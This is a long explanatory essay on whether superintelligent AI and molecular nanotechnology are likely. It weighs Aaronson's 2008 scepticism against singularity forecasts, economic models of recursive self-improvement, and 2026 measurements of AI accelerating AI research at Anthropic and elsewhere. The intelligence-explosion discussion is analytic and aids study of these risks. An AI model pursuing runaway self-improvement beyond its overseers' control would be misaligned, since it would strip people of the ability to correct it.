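# How likely superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology are, and how to weigh them against war, disease and climate change

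## What the singularity narrative predicts and what the sceptic denies

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life afterwards. Most versions of the prediction rest on two inventions, neither of which exists today. Superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Molecular nanotechnology would use machines to build objects by placing atoms or small molecules one by one. Enthusiasts expect these inventions to end disease, scarcity and even death, partly by letting people copy their minds into computers. Some enthusiasts also warn that humanity might not survive the change.

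In September 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just read the best-known book on the singularity, published a short blog post arguing against it, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson 2008). He claimed that superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology are less likely within a century than people commonly suppose, and that their possibility does not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. Judging either claim requires knowing who had predicted what, and by when.

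### The authors of the prediction and their dates

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, supplied the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mainly intend the paper as a warning.

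Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four routes: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also accepted that the singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain.

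The engineer K. Eric Drexler contributed the other invention. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build products and copies of themselves. An assembler would work by mechanosynthesis, mechanically pressing a reactive molecule onto a chosen site to form a chemical bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contrasts this with ordinary chemical synthesis, which takes place in solution.

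Drexler's predicted date for assemblers is less clear than people tend to assume. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) says the 1986 book forecast them in thirty years, so around 2016. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, says that there was a general reluctance to name any date in those years, and that the clearest statement of the first decade came in 1994. Drexler then offered two "conservative" figures: twenty years for somebody counting on the benefits, and ten for somebody afraid that a competitor would get there first. Those are safety margins for planners more than forecasts. On either account, the dates have passed and nobody has built an assembler.

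The word "nanotechnology" has come to cover much more than molecular nanotechnology. Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review. After 1986, many researchers who already worked on thin coatings, small particles and transistors adopted it for their own fields, as Drexler (2006) recalls with some bitterness in *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Progress in those fields is real, but it is progress in molecular nanotechnology only if it helps someone place atoms to order. Drexler's own proposal changed too. He concluded that nobody needs tiny self-replicating machines, and Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes the replacement, a molecular factory (or nanofactory) the size of a microwave oven that turns pure industrial chemicals into atomically precise products. So when Aaronson wrote of "molecular nanobots", he used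 the popular image of 1986. By 2008 the serious proposal was the factory, whose products would include tiny machines, such as medical ones.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put both technologies on one timeline. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted advanced nanotechnology around 2025, a computer that could pass the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a human by 2029, and the singularity in about 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces the 2045 date largely to an extrapolation of computing hardware. On Kurzweil's figures, the computing capacity that industry produces each year would reach a billion times that of all human brains today in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts questions why he chose a billion, since the same figures have yearly production matching all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil's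 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates.

These authors did not all forecast the same machine. Most later writers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, from scientific research to social skills and wisdom. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and are worse than one person at many other tasks, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom forecast that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of this century.

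Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A machine could pass a Turing test without being an AGI. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date for it means little without the definition used.

### Three things called the singularity

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mixing up several ideas under the word "singularity". He separated three of them, each with a modest version and a strong one.

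Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which can be used to predict when technologies will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon is the idea that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as smart.

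The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good: AI systems improve AI systems, and their ability grows rapidly as a result. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs more chip production as well.

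The modest versions support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky gave the example of somebody who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person has predicted what would be unpredictable beyond the event horizon, and has assumed a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. So a long run of smooth progress supports accelerating change, but it is weak evidence about whether a feedback loop will eventually take over.

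A reader commenting on Aaronson's post pointed out that exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, so it contains no singularity in the strict sense. Aaronson replied that you get one if the timescale of growth itself keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years. No physical quantity can do this for ever, but the singularity metaphor requires growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, and in steady exponential growth that rate is constant.

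Aaronson himself objected to the strong event horizon. Vinge had distinguished a mind like ours running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, from something better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Aaronson replied that, according to the theory of computation, every computer above a modest threshold can simulate every other, though some do so more slowly, so there is a ceiling on what kinds of thing a machine can compute. A person who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be formidable, but we could still follow history by watching it in extreme slow motion. This is a good argument against incomprehensibility in principle but a weaker one against incomprehensibility in practice, because the theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. Superintelligence as Bostrom defined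 it also only has to be much better than us, not incomprehensible.

### Two claims and five reasons

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the singularity story dramatic, simple and wrong before Aaronson published his own sceptical post on 7 September (*Archive for September, 2008*). Aaronson's post deserves a longer look because it makes a claim about probability and a claim about priorities in the same sentence.

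The probability claim concerns credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know. If you have watched someone put three red balls and seven white ones into a bag, your credence that the first ball out will be red should be 0.3. A friend who saw only that both colours went in might reasonably say 0.5. Credences about AI are like the friend's. In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky objected that Aaronson had mistaken his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it is far away. Aaronson answered that he claimed little positive knowledge and had offered "just a probabilistic guess". He suspected that they really disagreed over Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key", because he thought AI, like cancer, was a problem with a million little keys.

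The priorities claim depends on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A clinic certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. A research project with a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of 20 lives. Philosophers dispute whether one should always choose the option with the higher expected value, but the example shows that a low credence in an outcome does not by itself determine its priority.

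So the probability claim can be true while the priorities claim is false. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he thought even a small probability of explosive growth would be worth planning for because it would change the expected returns to investment so much. He did not conclude that other problems should wait, though someone who thought the stakes were large enough to outweigh everything else could.

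The reverse combination is just as coherent. Robin Hanson, also an economist, replied to Aaronson in *Aaronson on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) seemed likely within half a century or so. He nevertheless agreed that the arrival of such minds would not necessarily fix despotism, death, poverty or ecological collapse. If that is right, those problems still need work even though the breakthrough is probable. Hanson also said that the scenario deserved more attention than global warming. This does not quite contradict Aaronson, who denied that speculative technology cancels the duty to deal with present problems, but did not rank the two in that sentence.

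Both claims are milder than the rest of the post, where Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, doubted that the singularity would come even by 2300, and suggested spreading the Enlightenment to the rest of the world as "a reasonable first step". He softened two of these points in the comments, saying that his timing assumed no unforeseen upheaval, which he called far from a safe assumption, and that universal Enlightenment was not a precondition for further technical progress. For readers testing his views in 2026, the milder and stronger claims need to be judged separately, because fast progress in AI could disprove "centuries or millennia" without disproving "less likely than commonly supposed".

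He gave five reasons, and offered them as reasons for not spending his own life worrying about the singularity:

- Researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer before building human-level AI, so nobody can say how far off it is.
- The more distant a goal, the greater the chance that people approaching it will discover it was the wrong goal.
- Capable people already think about the singularity, so by comparative advantage everyone else has less need to.
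- The Doomsday Argument, which holds that we should be surprised to find ourselves among the very first of all humans who will ever live, is a check on hopes of a vast future.
- His experience of AI research, which included programming robots to pass a ball at Cornell, was of a field with exciting progress behind it and a very long way to go.

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Comparative advantage would apply even if superintelligence were certain, since it concerns who should do the work. The unanswered prerequisite questions are evidence of ignorance, which widens the range of plausible dates at both ends, as Yudkowsky complained. The commenter Michael Vassar reversed the Doomsday Argument, arguing that we should expect a short human future if nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology do arrive and somebody uses them to cause extinction.

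One argument for attending to other things does depend on the singularity being far off. When a reader asked whether anyone could prepare for it, Aaronson replied that if it is many centuries away, we can hardly know how to prepare or whether our preparations would do more harm than good.

### Possible, likely within a century, likely soon

Aaronson conceded a good deal to Kurzweil. He agreed that suffering is not worth keeping for its ennobling effects, that overcoming nature through technology is not wrong, and that machines that argued for their rights with originality and wit should get them. He called Kurzweil's whole vision "compatible with all known laws of physics" and said it might happen if humans survive long enough.

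That concession amounts to "possible", meaning that nature permits it, with no date attached. "Likely within a century" adds a deadline (2108, counting from the post) and a credence above one half. "Likely soon" shortens the deadline to a few decades, as with Kurzweil's date of 2045. Anything likely soon is also likely within a century, and therefore possible, but neither inference works in reverse.

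Someone can accept every calculation Drexler made about what molecules can do and still expect molecular nanotechnology to be a long way off. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to the full technology, with no noticeable acceleration, and inferred that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, however, his percentages imply roughly 60 to 240 more years.

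"Soon" and "near" are also vague. Aaronson counted dates as late as 2300 as "near", and Overcoming Bias' *When Is "Soon"?* notes that the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the singularity as possibly coming "within centuries". It is safer to give years. A person could consistently assign a probability of 0.95 to superintelligence being physically possible, 0.6 to someone building it by 2108 and 0.1 to someone building it by 2045. A proof that it is physically possible would raise the 0.95 but might barely change the 0.1.

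## Whether machines that improve themselves would quickly become superintelligent

Kurzweil's argument for the date 2045 has little in common with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, though people often quote the two together. Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing. Good's argument relies on feedback, in which machines design better machines, and that could happen even if computers never got cheaper.

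### From cheap computing to 2045

In AI Impacts' reconstruction of Kurzweil's calculation, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The world by then spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together have about the same capacity. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's spending buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is what he required for the singularity.

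This calculation measures only hardware. Kurzweil agreed elsewhere in the book that hardware is not enough, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He concluded that the hardware and software for human-level intelligence would both exist by the end of the 2020s.

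Kurzweil's argument depends on its software premise, which he supported least. As AI Impacts observes, he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so he gave no reason to expect the two to arrive together. Doubling a scanner's resolution also doesn't double anyone's understanding of the brain. AI has improved enormously since 2005, mainly because engineers trained neural networks on huge amounts of data, and copying the brain's design from scans hardly contributed at all. If a machine does pass the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's prediction will have come true for a different reason than the one he gave.

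### What the explosion argument assumes

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That word covers a gap. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), no explosion need follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

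1. People build an AI that is at least as good at designing AI as they are.
2. That AI designs a better one.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system.
4. Each round takes little time.
5. The process continues until AI is far beyond the best humans.

Good's reasoning supports the second premise. Chalmers defended the third, which he called the proportionality thesis, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this very weak evidence because it is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that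 it measures design ability instead of intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as the effort going into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement takes. If the AI supplies the effort itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. With the numbers Bostrom chose, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

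The argument therefore depends on the reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware, and asked readers to imagine AI doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Economists have estimated that sustaining it from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold rise in research effort, which means recalcitrance was rising.

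A better argument for fast progress depends more on how many researchers AI could supply than on how good each one would be, and quantity is easier to reason about. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today. A company with an AI only as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies.

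### Where the growth might fail

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. His first objection is that this claim carries a heavy burden of proof, because very few things grow exponentially or faster for long. In a famous 1960 model, world population reached infinity in 2026; demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that the claim that intelligence will keep accelerating until machines exceed us by as much as we exceed mice starts with a low probability, and that a few suggestive considerations cannot raise it much.

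That objection is fair against the claim it targets, but the claim is extreme. By Thorstad's arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. He considers that too slow for an explosion, but it would be fast enough to count against Aaronson, whose deadline was a century. (At 2% a year, the same growth would take almost 350 years.) Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also only has to be much better than the best humans, which may take far less growth than it would take to match the gap between people and mice.

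Physical limits are real, but they are a weak objection to rapid self-improvement. Growth in hardware will slow at some point, because transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat when engineers push more energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But it may not slow before machines become superintelligent. A human brain runs on roughly twenty watts, so physics evidently permits human-level intelligence with very little energy, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would run on chips that companies already own.

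Bottlenecks are more serious. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. The parts of AI research that may be hard to speed up include experiments that need scarce computing power, training runs that take months, getting good data, and human judgement about which experiments are worth running. One reply is that people can automate these parts too. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough, but it is very uncertain whether it would. A July article for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the possible bottlenecks and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

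Thorstad also argues that computers' abilities improve far more slowly than their hardware. Researchers who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

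Intelligence has no natural unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is thus exponential growth in odds, and neither scale is more correct than the other. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much a gain in AI ability speeds up the research that produces the next gain. The answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure ability, because the units cancel. The part of Thorstad's objection that still stands is his demand for evidence that more capable AI speeds up research enough.

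### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The remaining objection is that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones have been made. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says clever new researchers do not change this, because the problem itself is difficult.

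Growth economists have a simple model of the pond. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Let L be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much extra effort helps (it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way) and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). While people do the research, rising A drags growth down, and only hiring more people keeps it going.

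If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. L therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, because the added research more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and slows toward zero if r is below 1.

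With λ = 1, an r of 0.7 gives a β of about 1.43. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.43), so the next doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.25 instead, β is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to an 8-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.2 years | about 53 years |
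| 1 | the same | 3 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.25, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. Whether r is above or below 1 decides what happens over the long run, but over a few doublings it matters less than how long the first one takes, as the column for an eightfold gain shows. Millions of AI researchers working without rest could make that first doubling short.

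No real system would complete the infinite series. After fifty doublings at r = 1.25, software would be some 10¹⁵ times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would have to take under nine hours, which is less than many single experiments take. Progress would hit ceilings much earlier. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues also show that progress can come in spurts. Where training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost soon consists almost entirely of the other. In all these cases r falls as A rises, and once r drops below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress then continues without accelerating, though ten accelerating doublings before that point would still count as an explosion.

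Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, which doesn't settle the question. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, and by the best-known estimates both roughly triple every year. But both rates are uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as in one of the estimates they list, r is about 2.1. If it improves 2.5-fold, an estimate for the first stage of training the largest models, r is about 0.8. As for research input, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that input has lately been growing much faster than threefold a year, and that r is lower than these estimates.

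An r below 1 would not rule out accelerating progress, because the model above holds the number of chips fixed. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that ideas may get harder to find, but if AI can replace human workers, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which it cannot do with people. The growing workforce can then make up for the harder ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues formalise this with two feedback loops, one between fields of research and one through investment. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors sends growth to infinity within six years. This route to superintelligence is slower than one through software alone, because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

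### Whether a faster mind is a better one

If Aaronson's argument from the theory of computation is right, a machine produced by a long series of self-improvements would have only one advantage over a person, which is speed. He argues that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out a superintelligence's program by hand.

The theorem is correct, but differences in speed can be large enough to decide whether a machine can solve a problem in practice. A brute-force search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, at a billion checks a second, would take about 40 trillion years, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. A machine using a shortcut might solve the same problem in a second.

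Universality also concerns only running a program that somebody already has. It does not help anyone find the program, and finding it is most of what we mean by intelligence. A physicist who can check every line of general relativity could not necessarily have discovered it. The person running a program by hand on paper might understand even less, since they could follow every rule correctly for a lifetime without learning what the calculation was about.

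Aaronson's argument does not rule out superintelligence. A mind exactly like a good mathematician's, running ten thousand times faster, would do ten thousand years of mathematics every year. It would gain less in fields where researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Such bottlenecks are a much better reason for doubt than the theory of computation.

### What people measured in 2026

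By 2026 there was data bearing on the argument, most of it from companies with an interest in the result. The data might show a temporary acceleration or one that sustains itself. If every researcher got a tool that doubled their output once, progress would speed up for a while, then slow again as the ideas got harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the difference with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices any acceleration.

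Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close the loop was to sustaining itself in September. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points also double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point, enough to raise productivity by only about half. That figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

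The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also published in September, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Such a large disagreement between people using public data mostly shows how bad those data are. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

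The companies know more, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research the models do. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the share that Claude leads from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share Claude leads doesn't show how important those tasks were.

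OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still choosing the priorities. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) that more than twenty researchers had made a similar guess in a paper published the same month as OpenAI's announcement. Based on tentative extrapolations, they expected AI to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

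Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and an overall factor above two described as plausible.

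METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It is the best evidence so far. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

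This surprised people who follow the subject professionally. In the spring, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that the acceleration is clear only if you include unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders cannot test.

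There are good reasons to doubt the twofold figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

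Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of what lay behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That may be true, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the point that distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a year of unusually fast progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, cites some sceptics at rival companies who think that Anthropic's even faster growth in spending on computing explains more than METR allows.

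Five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position and declared, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that the twofold threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so as of mid-November the claim is partly a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with a document from the day before it, in which the company said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

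The company's figures also contain the clearest sign of a bottleneck. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet progress only roughly doubled. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, but if coding really had become 45 times faster and nothing else had changed, a twofold overall gain would mean that coding used to take about half of the time. Making it faster still would then achieve almost nothing, and further acceleration would have to come from the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. In June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, dismissed the company's evidence as just faster coding under human control. METR also found people in charge and AI working mainly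 as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

This is the right kind of evidence for Thorstad's purposes, but there isn't much of it. It comes from one company and covers one year, in which the pace roughly doubled, whereas the singularity hypothesis requires acceleration to continue through many rounds. It does count against the view that the feedback is too weak to notice.

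It also concerns a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could become ever better at improving algorithms without improving at the same rate in anything else, because the loop needs only the skills that feed back into AI research. Superintelligence, by definition, requires nearly all skills. In November, Naam compared forecasts built on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own daily work. He found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance in real work fell further behind the forecasts every month. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this gap might last because nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and in most fields the only supply is slow and expensive contact with the world. A machine that had mastered AI research inside a data centre would still have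 to learn medicine or diplomacy through such contact. How long that would take depends on how much of its skill in AI research carries over to other fields, which nobody has yet measured.

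## How to put a probability on a technology whose arrival no theory predicts

Models of self-improvement start from an AI that can do AI research about as well as people can. Neither they nor any other theory predicts when such an AI will be built. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson said a version of this problem was his most important reason for working on other things.

### From unanswered questions to centuries of work

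Aaronson compared human-level AI with the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Researchers can state that problem precisely but have no idea how to solve it, and they can't answer much easier questions that stand in the way. For problems like that, he had learned to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He hedged if pressed for a date. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of those who had tried earlier could say almost nothing useful about how far off a proof was.

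All of this supports refusing to give a date. Aaronson did give an estimate, "many more centuries or millennia", but only as what he would say if forced at gunpoint to guess.

Yudkowsky complained that Aaronson had mistaken ignorance for knowledge. We know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, he argued, so we know a clever shortcut is unlikely, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to rule one out. He added that a problem seems about as hard when its solution is near as when it is far off. Powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and they looked the same when they were five years away.

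Both of his examples are inventions that worked. A fair test would also count those that looked fifty years off and never arrived. But if the two kinds look alike in advance, how difficult an invention feels is poor evidence either way, and a probability has to be based on something else.

Michael Vassar, another commenter, objected specifically to the timescale of millennia. He could think of a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, but essentially none that had taken millennia. He also saw a conflict with another of Aaronson's reasons, that people approaching a very distant goal often discover it was the wrong one. If so, few fields would pursue the same goal for a thousand years, because most would succeed sooner or give up. Giving up would fit Aaronson's conclusion equally well, since it also means no human-level AI.

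### What Aaronson thinks he got wrong

In a 2009 podcast, Aaronson told Yudkowsky that his own "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, take thousands of years. After critics circulated the podcast, he conceded in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023) that he should have taken more seriously the prospect of AI changing civilisation within a decade.

Aaronson has a decent defence. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Instead, making neural networks bigger worked, which neither he, Aaronson nor most AI experts foresaw. Kurzweil did better, but his predicted dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe there was a sound method behind them. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have given him the right answer. When he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took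 a temporary position at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety.

He later added, more awkwardly for him, that in 2014 it had occurred to him that somebody could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying this.

Many experts relied on theory that turned out to be unreliable. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, commented under Aaronson's post that in 2010 researchers thought they understood learning fairly well, and their theory made this kind of progress look impossible with any foreseeable method. Radically new methods, he wrote, could as easily have taken a thousand years as a hundred. He concluded that researchers had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

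This weakens the argument from prerequisite questions more than Aaronson's own account of his mistake does. He says that progress since 2012 has been almost entirely empirical, and that nobody understands deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which size. So the machines got much better even though the easier questions are still open. P versus NP was a misleading model for AI because a proof can't leave out a step, whereas engineers often build things they can't explain.

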